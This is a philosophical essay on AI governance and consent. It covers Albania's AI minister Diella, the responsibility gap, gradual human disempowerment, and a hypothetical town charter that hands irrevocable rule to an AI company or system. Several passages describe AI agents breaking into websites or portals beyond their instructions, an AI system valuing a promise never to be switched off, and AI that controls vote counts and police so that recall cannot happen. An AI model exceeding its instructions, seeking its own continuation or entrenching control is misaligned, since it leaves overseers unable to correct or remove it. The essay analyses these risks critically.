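In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement. Diella had previously been a virtual assistant on the government's services website. Rama said that it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders, and that this would make them free of corruption.

Diella is called a minister but has a lesser legal position, because Albania's constitution allows only people eligible for parliament to become ministers. The president's decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so he answers for it politically. Under Albanian procurement law, the public body making a purchase awards the contract, and a losing bidder can complain to a review commission. If Diella ranked the bids, the bidder would therefore still have a complaint against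 a public body. When Rama announced the appointment, however, the government did not explain what human oversight there would be.

This is a delegation, because the government can change Diella or switch it off. It also leaves considerable power with the people who run Diella. In December 2025 Albania's anti-corruption prosecutors had the director and deputy director of the state agency that developed Diella placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The case concerned the officials' conduct, not any decision by Diella. But an AI system can produce corrupt results if someone who takes bribes controls its instructions or data.

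### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody may be fairly answerable for some of what learning systems do. He called this the responsibility gap. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is fairly answerable for what a machine does only if he can control it and predict its behaviour well enough.
2. A learning system can come to act in ways that its makers and operators can neither control nor predict.
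3. They are therefore not fairly answerable for those acts.
4. The system cannot answer for them either, so nobody can.

The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* describes a similar gap in the law, saying that nobody can yet tell who is liable when an agent breaks into a company without being instructed to. This fairly describes the difficulty with criminal intent but is too sweeping for civil claims, since a defendant in California can no longer use the agent's autonomy as a defense.

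Crooked Timber's *If a chatbot prompt like ‘find Australian medicine statistics’* (2026) argues that software cannot take the blame. It notes that when failures at two Australian telephone companies left people unable to reach the emergency number, everyone blamed the companies, not their computers. The post argues that if an agent breaches a website, either the user who gave it the task or the company that produced it made a mistake and should pay. If nobody can work out which, they should be jointly and severally liable, meaning that the victim can collect the full loss from either and they can divide the cost between themselves.

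The post accepts most of Matthias's second step, saying that nobody can find out why a large model acted as it did by inspecting its hundreds of billions of numbers. It treats this as a reason for companies to remove risky abilities, such as logging in to websites or making payments. The first step is therefore the one to reject. A man who keeps a tiger in his garden is responsible if it bites someone, even though he can't predict when it will bite or whom, because he knows that tigers bite and chose to keep one.

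This answer is convincing for developers who know that their agents sometimes exceed their instructions. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* quotes Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, who says an agent's autonomy always begins with something a human gives it, such as a task or a password. He adds that the agent then decides how to reach the goal, but the people who gave it the means still made a choice.

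The answer works less well for users. Suppose a student asks an AI agent for medicine statistics, and the agent breaks into a website, causing $90,000 of damage. Nobody can establish whose mistake it was, and the developer is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the student could owe the whole $90,000 for typing an innocent request. The victim's need for the money does not make the student de facto responsible for the break-in. The Medicare case did not raise this problem because OpenAI both developed and ran the model.

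The developer and the user may also both have taken every reasonable precaution against a harm that nobody had reason to expect. The law can still make the developer pay, as it makes the florist pay for harm her driver causes, because the developer profits from the agent and can insure against the loss. This closes the gap in legal liability, but still leaves nobody to blame for the harm.

The comparison with the tiger also assumes that the keeper can put it back in its cage. If an operator gave an AI system control that nobody could take back, he could not prevent what it did afterwards, but he would still be responsible for giving it that control.

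## Whether consent could give AI systems or their operators irrevocable control

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies to AI without any machine seizing it. Governments respond to their citizens partly because citizens vote, but also because governments need their taxes and labour and depend on soldiers and police officers who can refuse orders. States funded mainly by oil can more easily ignore their people because they have less need to tax them. If AI systems did most of the work and taxes on their profits supplied most public revenue, any government could be in that position. Citizens might still vote, but the politicians they elected would rely on AI systems to draft the laws and explain what they mean.

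AI systems or their operators could gain irrevocable control without anyone choosing that outcome. A company might replace its managers with software because a rival has become faster, and a ministry might automate its offices to save money. Each step may be sensible, but together they can produce a result that nobody would have agreed to.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios in which people gradually lose influence assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted in the meantime. This assumption may be wrong, since a society whose economy was breaking down might stop building data centres. But people could also hand over control deliberately, and whether such an agreement would bind them does not depend on whether the forecast is correct.

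Kulveit and colleagues leave aside whether the institutions they describe are just. In *AI and the Social Contract*, Chung and Schiff (2025) compare the present use of AI in government with the theories of Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau, Rawls and Nozick. They find that this use falls short of all five, partly because people seldom get a real chance to agree or object. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a scenario in which people are "happy slaves" of an AI system that chooses their dinner, their job and how they vote. No published work seems to apply the debate over slavery contracts to rule by AI, so applying it to the town described below is an inference from what Nozick, Block and the others wrote about people and governments, and none of them has endorsed it.

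### A charter for a town

A company offers to run a town of 10,000 adults with an AI system that will set the budget, direct the police and decide court cases. It promises lower taxes and pays each adult $2,000 to sign a charter. The charter permanently gives the company the final say on all these matters. Residents will have no vote on its decisions and no procedure for dismissing it.

All 10,000 adults might sign, or 9,600 might sign while 400 refuse. The charter might let a majority of residents dismiss the company after five years. It might also name the AI system itself as the ruler, in which case the company would only build the system and hand it over.

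### A company that rules through AI

A company that governs through AI is a human ruler using an unusually powerful tool, so the older arguments apply to it directly. Its directors choose the system's goals and can change them, and under current liability rules the company could not avoid liability by blaming its software. The charter is a pact of subjection if the company governs in its own name and nobody can dismiss it.

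The company would find it hard to leave the 400 who refuse outside its authority. It could exempt them from its taxes, but someone would have to hear the case if a signer accused one of them of theft. Nozick might let the company stop them from holding trials it did not trust if it compensated them, but that would not give it authority over the rest of their lives.

If people live for about sixty years after turning eighteen, about 170 young people in the town will come of age each year. So even if everyone signs the charter, within three years more than 400 adults will be living under it without having signed.

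Kinsella thinks people can transfer their property but not their bodies. On his view, the residents could use the charter to give the company the town's money and buildings for good, but any peaceful resident could still withdraw his consent to its police and courts.

This division may protect people less than it seems. In comments on Ancap Joker's *Who owns my body?* (2026), Kinsella says that someone who had signed away all his future property could still use a charity's house and eat its food, because his creditor could not take what belonged to the charity. But if the residents had also transferred the town's roads to the company, it could turn away the charity's lorries. A resident would still own his body but might be unable to get food without the company's permission.

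The company might claim to govern newcomers as the owner of a shopping mall governs shoppers. Kinsella is sceptical of this defence of existing states, because the people who make it do not really claim that citizens signed a contract. The town's residents did sign a contract, but only on their own behalf.

A right to dismiss the company after five years would satisfy Ellerman more easily than it would satisfy Frederick. If the company governed in the residents' name, five years would be a familiar term of office, and Ellerman could call the arrangement delegation. But Frederick's fixed-term contracts end unless the slave renews them, so his reasoning would require each resident's submission to lapse unless that resident signed again. The charter would continue unless a majority voted against it, so a resident who wanted to dismiss the company might lose the vote by 5,100 to 4,900 and remain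 under its orders.

As Chung and Schiff recount, Locke held that legislators who violate people's natural rights put themselves at war with the people and lose their authority. On that view, the residents could rightfully dismiss a company that abused its power even if the charter gave them no way to recall it, though they would still need a way to remove it in practice.

### An AI system as the ruler

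If an AI system cannot hold rights, the residents cannot alienate their self-government to it. Similarly, a man who signs a deed giving his house to a bulldozer still owns the house, because a bulldozer cannot own anything. At most, the residents have waived their right to govern themselves, and they can withdraw that waiver. In practice, whoever could change the system's instructions would hold the power, so the company would probably be the ruler after all.

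*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) argues that current AI systems lack genuine agency, partly because they operate within rigid limits set by the objectives people programmed into them. OpenAI's agent entered a government portal that nobody had told it to enter, so "rigid" seems too strong, but an agent can exceed its instructions without having purposes of its own. A party to a contract must also be able to take on obligations and answer for breaking them, and no current AI system can do that in law.

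Kinsella thinks a child comes to own itself because it directly controls its body, and he says the same argument might apply to an intelligent, sentient computer that "woke up." A future AI system that owned itself could perhaps also own other things and make contracts.

It is still unclear what such a system would receive from the town. The company gets revenue, and the rich man in Block's story gets a servant to command. Frederick describes a slavery contract as an agreement between two persons who each hope it will improve their lives. A system with no interests would gain nothing by ruling, but one with an interest in continuing to run might value a promise that nobody would switch it off. The residents could perhaps bind themselves to keep that promise, but it would not entitle the system to govern them. The town could remove the system from power without switching it off, just as voters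 can dismiss a governor without killing him.

Under Hobbes's social contract, the residents could make an AI system their ruler even if it cannot sign anything, because the ruler is not a party to the agreement and promises nothing. In the formula that Ellerman quotes, each person tells every other person that he gives up his right to govern himself, on condition that the others do the same.

Suppose the 10,000 residents of a town agree with one another to be ruled by an AI system. The parties to an agreement can usually cancel it together, so if all the residents wanted the system gone, no party would remain to object. Hobbes argued that subjects who depose their sovereign take from him something that is already his own, but this argument works only for a ruler that can own something. A single resident could not withdraw while the other 9,999 held him to his word. The agreement could therefore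 bind each resident irrevocably even if the whole town could still cancel it.

Naming the system as ruler would also leave a resident with nobody to appeal to. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) warns that rule by algorithm becomes "governance by no one" when decisions lack reasons, identifiable authors and meaningful reconsideration. If the system wrongly awarded a woman's house to her neighbour, the company could say it had no authority to change the decision, and the system might repeat its first answer.

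The table sets out what each writer's view implies for the charter.

| Writer | All sign, with no recall | 400 refuse | Majority recall after five years | AI system as ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick | Binds the signers, because adults may contract out of a voluntary framework | Does not bind the 400, because nobody may make this choice for them | Valid if the signers chose these terms | Consent may permit what the system does, but a transfer needs a recipient that can hold rights |
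| Block | Binds the signers, by force if necessary, because owners can sell what they own | The 400 stay free, because they sold nothing | Valid if the contract says so | No sale unless the system can own things, though its owner could buy |
| Frederick | Invalid, because signers could never correct a mistake | Invalid for the 400, because they did not agree | Valid only if each signer's submission ends unless he renews it | Does not fit his account, which requires a person on each side |
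| Barnett | Courts may not force a signer to obey once he withdraws, because he keeps the right to control himself | The 400 owe nothing | Signers may withdraw sooner but may owe money | The signers keep the same right |
| Kinsella | Property may pass for good, but signers may withdraw consent to force | Does not affect the 400 or their property | Signers may withdraw consent to force before five years are up | Property passes only if the system can own it |
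| Ellerman | Void, because people can only delegate self-government | Void whether or not they refuse | Valid if the ruler governs in the residents' name | Residents may use the system as a tool but cannot make it their sovereign |

### When people have nothing left to do

Ellerman's argument starts from the fact that a slave still does the work himself. If A is B's slave and weaves carpets, the law treats them as though B alone had made them. If a machine wove the carpets while A sat in the garden, the law would be right to treat A as not having made them.

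An AI system could do much of the work of governing the town, such as drafting the budget, paying the bills and deciding court cases. No resident does this work under orders, so the law does not treat a resident's actions as someone else's. Ellerman's argument still applies where the system gives people orders. A man who moves his fence because the court told him to has decided to move it, and he is still responsible if it falls on someone. But when the system deducts a fine from his bank account, he does nothing. The argument is therefore weakest where an AI system could rule people most completely, because the system would not need their obedience.

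Ellerman's best answer would be to compare the residents with Harriet, the baker whose marriage made her a legal dependant. The residents are as able to govern themselves the day after they sign as the day before, yet the charter treats them as people who need someone else to govern them. This argument applies even if they do no work under the company's orders, but only if they stay capable of self-government.

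Forty years later, the town's residents might be unable to govern themselves. Perhaps none of them has ever drawn up a budget or judged a dispute, and everyone who once knew how has died. *When Autonomy Breaks* warns that people who lose their autonomy cannot vote freely or choose how to spend their lives. Ellerman accepts that the law may treat people as dependants if they really cannot manage for themselves. If the residents lost that ability, the charter would correctly describe them as dependants, and his objection to it would no longer apply.

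A person who cannot draft a budget does not necessarily need a guardian. Most voters could not run a finance ministry, but they choose between people who say they can. A man with severe dementia, by contrast, may be unable to weigh even simple choices. There is little evidence so far that relying on AI takes away this more basic ability. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found users who treated the assistant as an authority and seemed to follow its scripts for personal decisions word for word. In data from user feedback, the potential for such disempowerment grew over time, for reasons the study could not establish. The users who let an assistant decide for them may still be able to decide for themselves.

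A town could nevertheless lose the ability to govern itself while each resident remained capable. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that the capacity to understand and contest a government is partly collective. It depends on trained clerks, public records and people used to meeting and arguing with one another. Losing these would make self-government harder to restore, but it would not turn 10,000 healthy adults into dependants.

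Even if the residents really were unable to run the town, that would not justify permanent control. A guardian loses his power over someone who recovers, and the town's children could learn to run it. A ruler that kept them from learning would be like a guardian who drugged his ward to keep the job. Ellerman could condemn this on the same Kantian ground as the brain implant, but he could not argue that the law misdescribed the residents.

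The other arguments against the charter, including Frederick's point about mistakes and the requirement of continuing consent, apply even if the residents have no work to do. Over forty years, Ellerman's argument may weaken as skills disappear, but the objection from people who never signed grows stronger as the signers die.

### A right of recall and the power to use it

A legal right to take power back may have no practical effect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people could keep formal authority after losing real influence. It counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it, so temporary delegation does not qualify.

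The legal right to end an AI system's rule and the practical power to end it can exist separately. Suppose the charter has no recall clause, but the AI system runs on computers in the basement of the town hall, and the residents could go back to running the town on paper the next day. They would have no legal right to end its rule, but they could easily do so by switching off the computers. Now suppose the charter allows recall after five years, and the residents vote by 8,000 to 2,000 to dismiss the company. If the company's AI system counts the votes, the residents have to trust it to report that the company lost. If it also controls an automated police force, no human officer can refuse to protect it. And if nobody else can run the water supply or pay the nurses, the majority may not dare to carry out their decision.

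Kulveit and colleagues explain that this loss of practical power could be so complete because rulers would no longer need people to carry out their orders. Even totalitarian rulers have had to keep their security forces content, but automated police and soldiers would remove that limit. AI surveillance might also let a government stop a protest before it began.

A recall could also be too expensive. If rebuilding a human administration would cost $20 million, each adult would have to contribute $2,000, the entire amount the company paid him to sign.

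The company may reply that it cannot safely stop in the middle. In his comments on Ancap Joker's article, Kinsella says that airline passengers agree to a flight they cannot leave after take-off, and that a patient cannot change his mind once the anaesthetic takes hold. Switching off the town's AI system in January might similarly leave people without heating. This is a good reason to keep the system running until someone else can take over. But passengers accept being unable to leave because the plane is going to land, so the comparison supports only a delay of weeks or months, during which the company should have to prepare the handover.

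Whether the residents have delegated their power or alienated it, in Ellerman's terms, should therefore depend on more than the charter's wording. If they can vote to dismiss the company but cannot make it leave, they have in effect lost their self-government for good. To have only delegated their power, they need to keep the means of taking it back. They could have human staff run the town for one week each year, count the votes by hand, and keep enough human police officers to enforce the result.

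These precautions cost money, and a neighbouring town without them could charge lower taxes. Kulveit and colleagues propose similar measures, such as requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but expect most limits on AI's influence to be only stopgaps. The more a limit costs, they argue, the stronger the incentive to evade it, so the limits would need wide international agreement. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi says every option he knows of is horrible, especially for anarchists who reject any collective way of steering the future.

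Libertarians who oppose slavery contracts, such as Barnett and Kinsella, protect each person's right to change his mind, but that right may not be enough to keep an AI system's control revocable. Residents who separately stop using the company's AI system cannot keep a human police force in existence, even if a hundred of them do so. To keep the power of recall, the residents may have to pay for a human force together, which could mean taxing people who would rather not contribute.

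### The case for giving up control

The strongest reason to accept the charter is that the AI system might govern better than people do. Kulveit and colleagues concede that an automated state could have less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient public services. A town whose council takes bribes might gain a great deal.

Giving up the right of recall could also have benefits. Elected councils tend to spend money on what voters will notice before the next election, and an angry majority can dismiss a judge for protecting an unpopular minority. Societies already use institutions such as constitutions and independent central banks to make some decisions harder for a majority to control.

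*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) calls apparent neutrality and demonstrated efficiency "brittle foundations" for an AI system's authority. That is right about apparent neutrality, since a system can look impartial and still treat people unfairly. Demonstrated efficiency is a better reason to rely on a system. If careful tests showed that the system convicted fewer innocent people than human judges did, the town would have a good reason to use it, but only while the results stayed good, and they could change when the company updated or sold it. Good results support delegating power to the system, subject to review, much more clearly than they support giving up the right to take that power back.

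A more ambitious proposal is to replace voting with an AI system that captures people's political preferences more accurately than an election. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) asks why this should not be done. One of its answers is that legitimacy requires informed consent, and people cannot commit themselves to something they do not understand. That understanding need not be detailed, or most surgery would be ruled out. But a patient can learn the main risks of an operation that lasts a few hours, while nobody can describe the risks of every future version of a system that will govern a town permanently.

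Its better answer, which draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, is that citizens of a democracy should share control equally. Suppose B only ever ordered A to do what A already wanted to do. A's days would go well, but only for as long as B chose. An AI system that correctly predicted every resident's preferences would leave residents in the same position, because they could do nothing if its predictions became wrong.

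To illustrate what a right of recall might be worth, suppose the charter has a 95 per cent chance of working well and making each adult $300 a year better off, and a 5 per cent chance of working badly and costing each adult $3,000 a year. Over sixty years with no recall, the expected gain is $8,100 per adult, so the charter is worth signing if the only alternative is to do without the system. If the residents could dismiss a bad ruler after five years, the expected gain would rise to $16,350, because each adult's losses under a bad ruler would stop at $15,000 instead of reaching $180,000.

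A defender of the charter can reply that the residents might dismiss a good ruler by mistake, which would cost each of them $16,500 in gains over the remaining fifty-five years. On these figures, giving up recall would be better only if the chance of that mistake were above about 53 per cent. The figures are invented, so they can't settle the matter, and a town with very unreliable voters might do better without recall. But such a town could first try a less drastic change, such as requiring two votes a year apart, which would prevent many hasty dismissals without making a bad ruler permanent.

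Some people might want to be ruled by an AI system even if they gained no money from it. The system might spare Frederick's anxious slave the pain of choosing and also make better decisions than he would, so it would be hard to call him foolish for accepting. Others would find being ruled this way distressing. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), which treats AI as an agent to which governments delegate tasks, warns that citizens may feel they have lost control over their lives when AI exercises power.

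The anxious man has a good claim to let an AI system choose his job, his meals and his home, but he does not need the charter for that. He also cannot justify the charter to the neighbours who would have to live under the same police and courts. He may object that even a right of recall is a burden, because he would worry about whether to use it. Frederick makes a similar point about slaves who are free to leave. But the anxious man could stay at home on the day of the vote, or ask the AI system how to vote. If the town gave up its right of recall to spare him the worry, his neighbours would have no comparable way to protect themselves.
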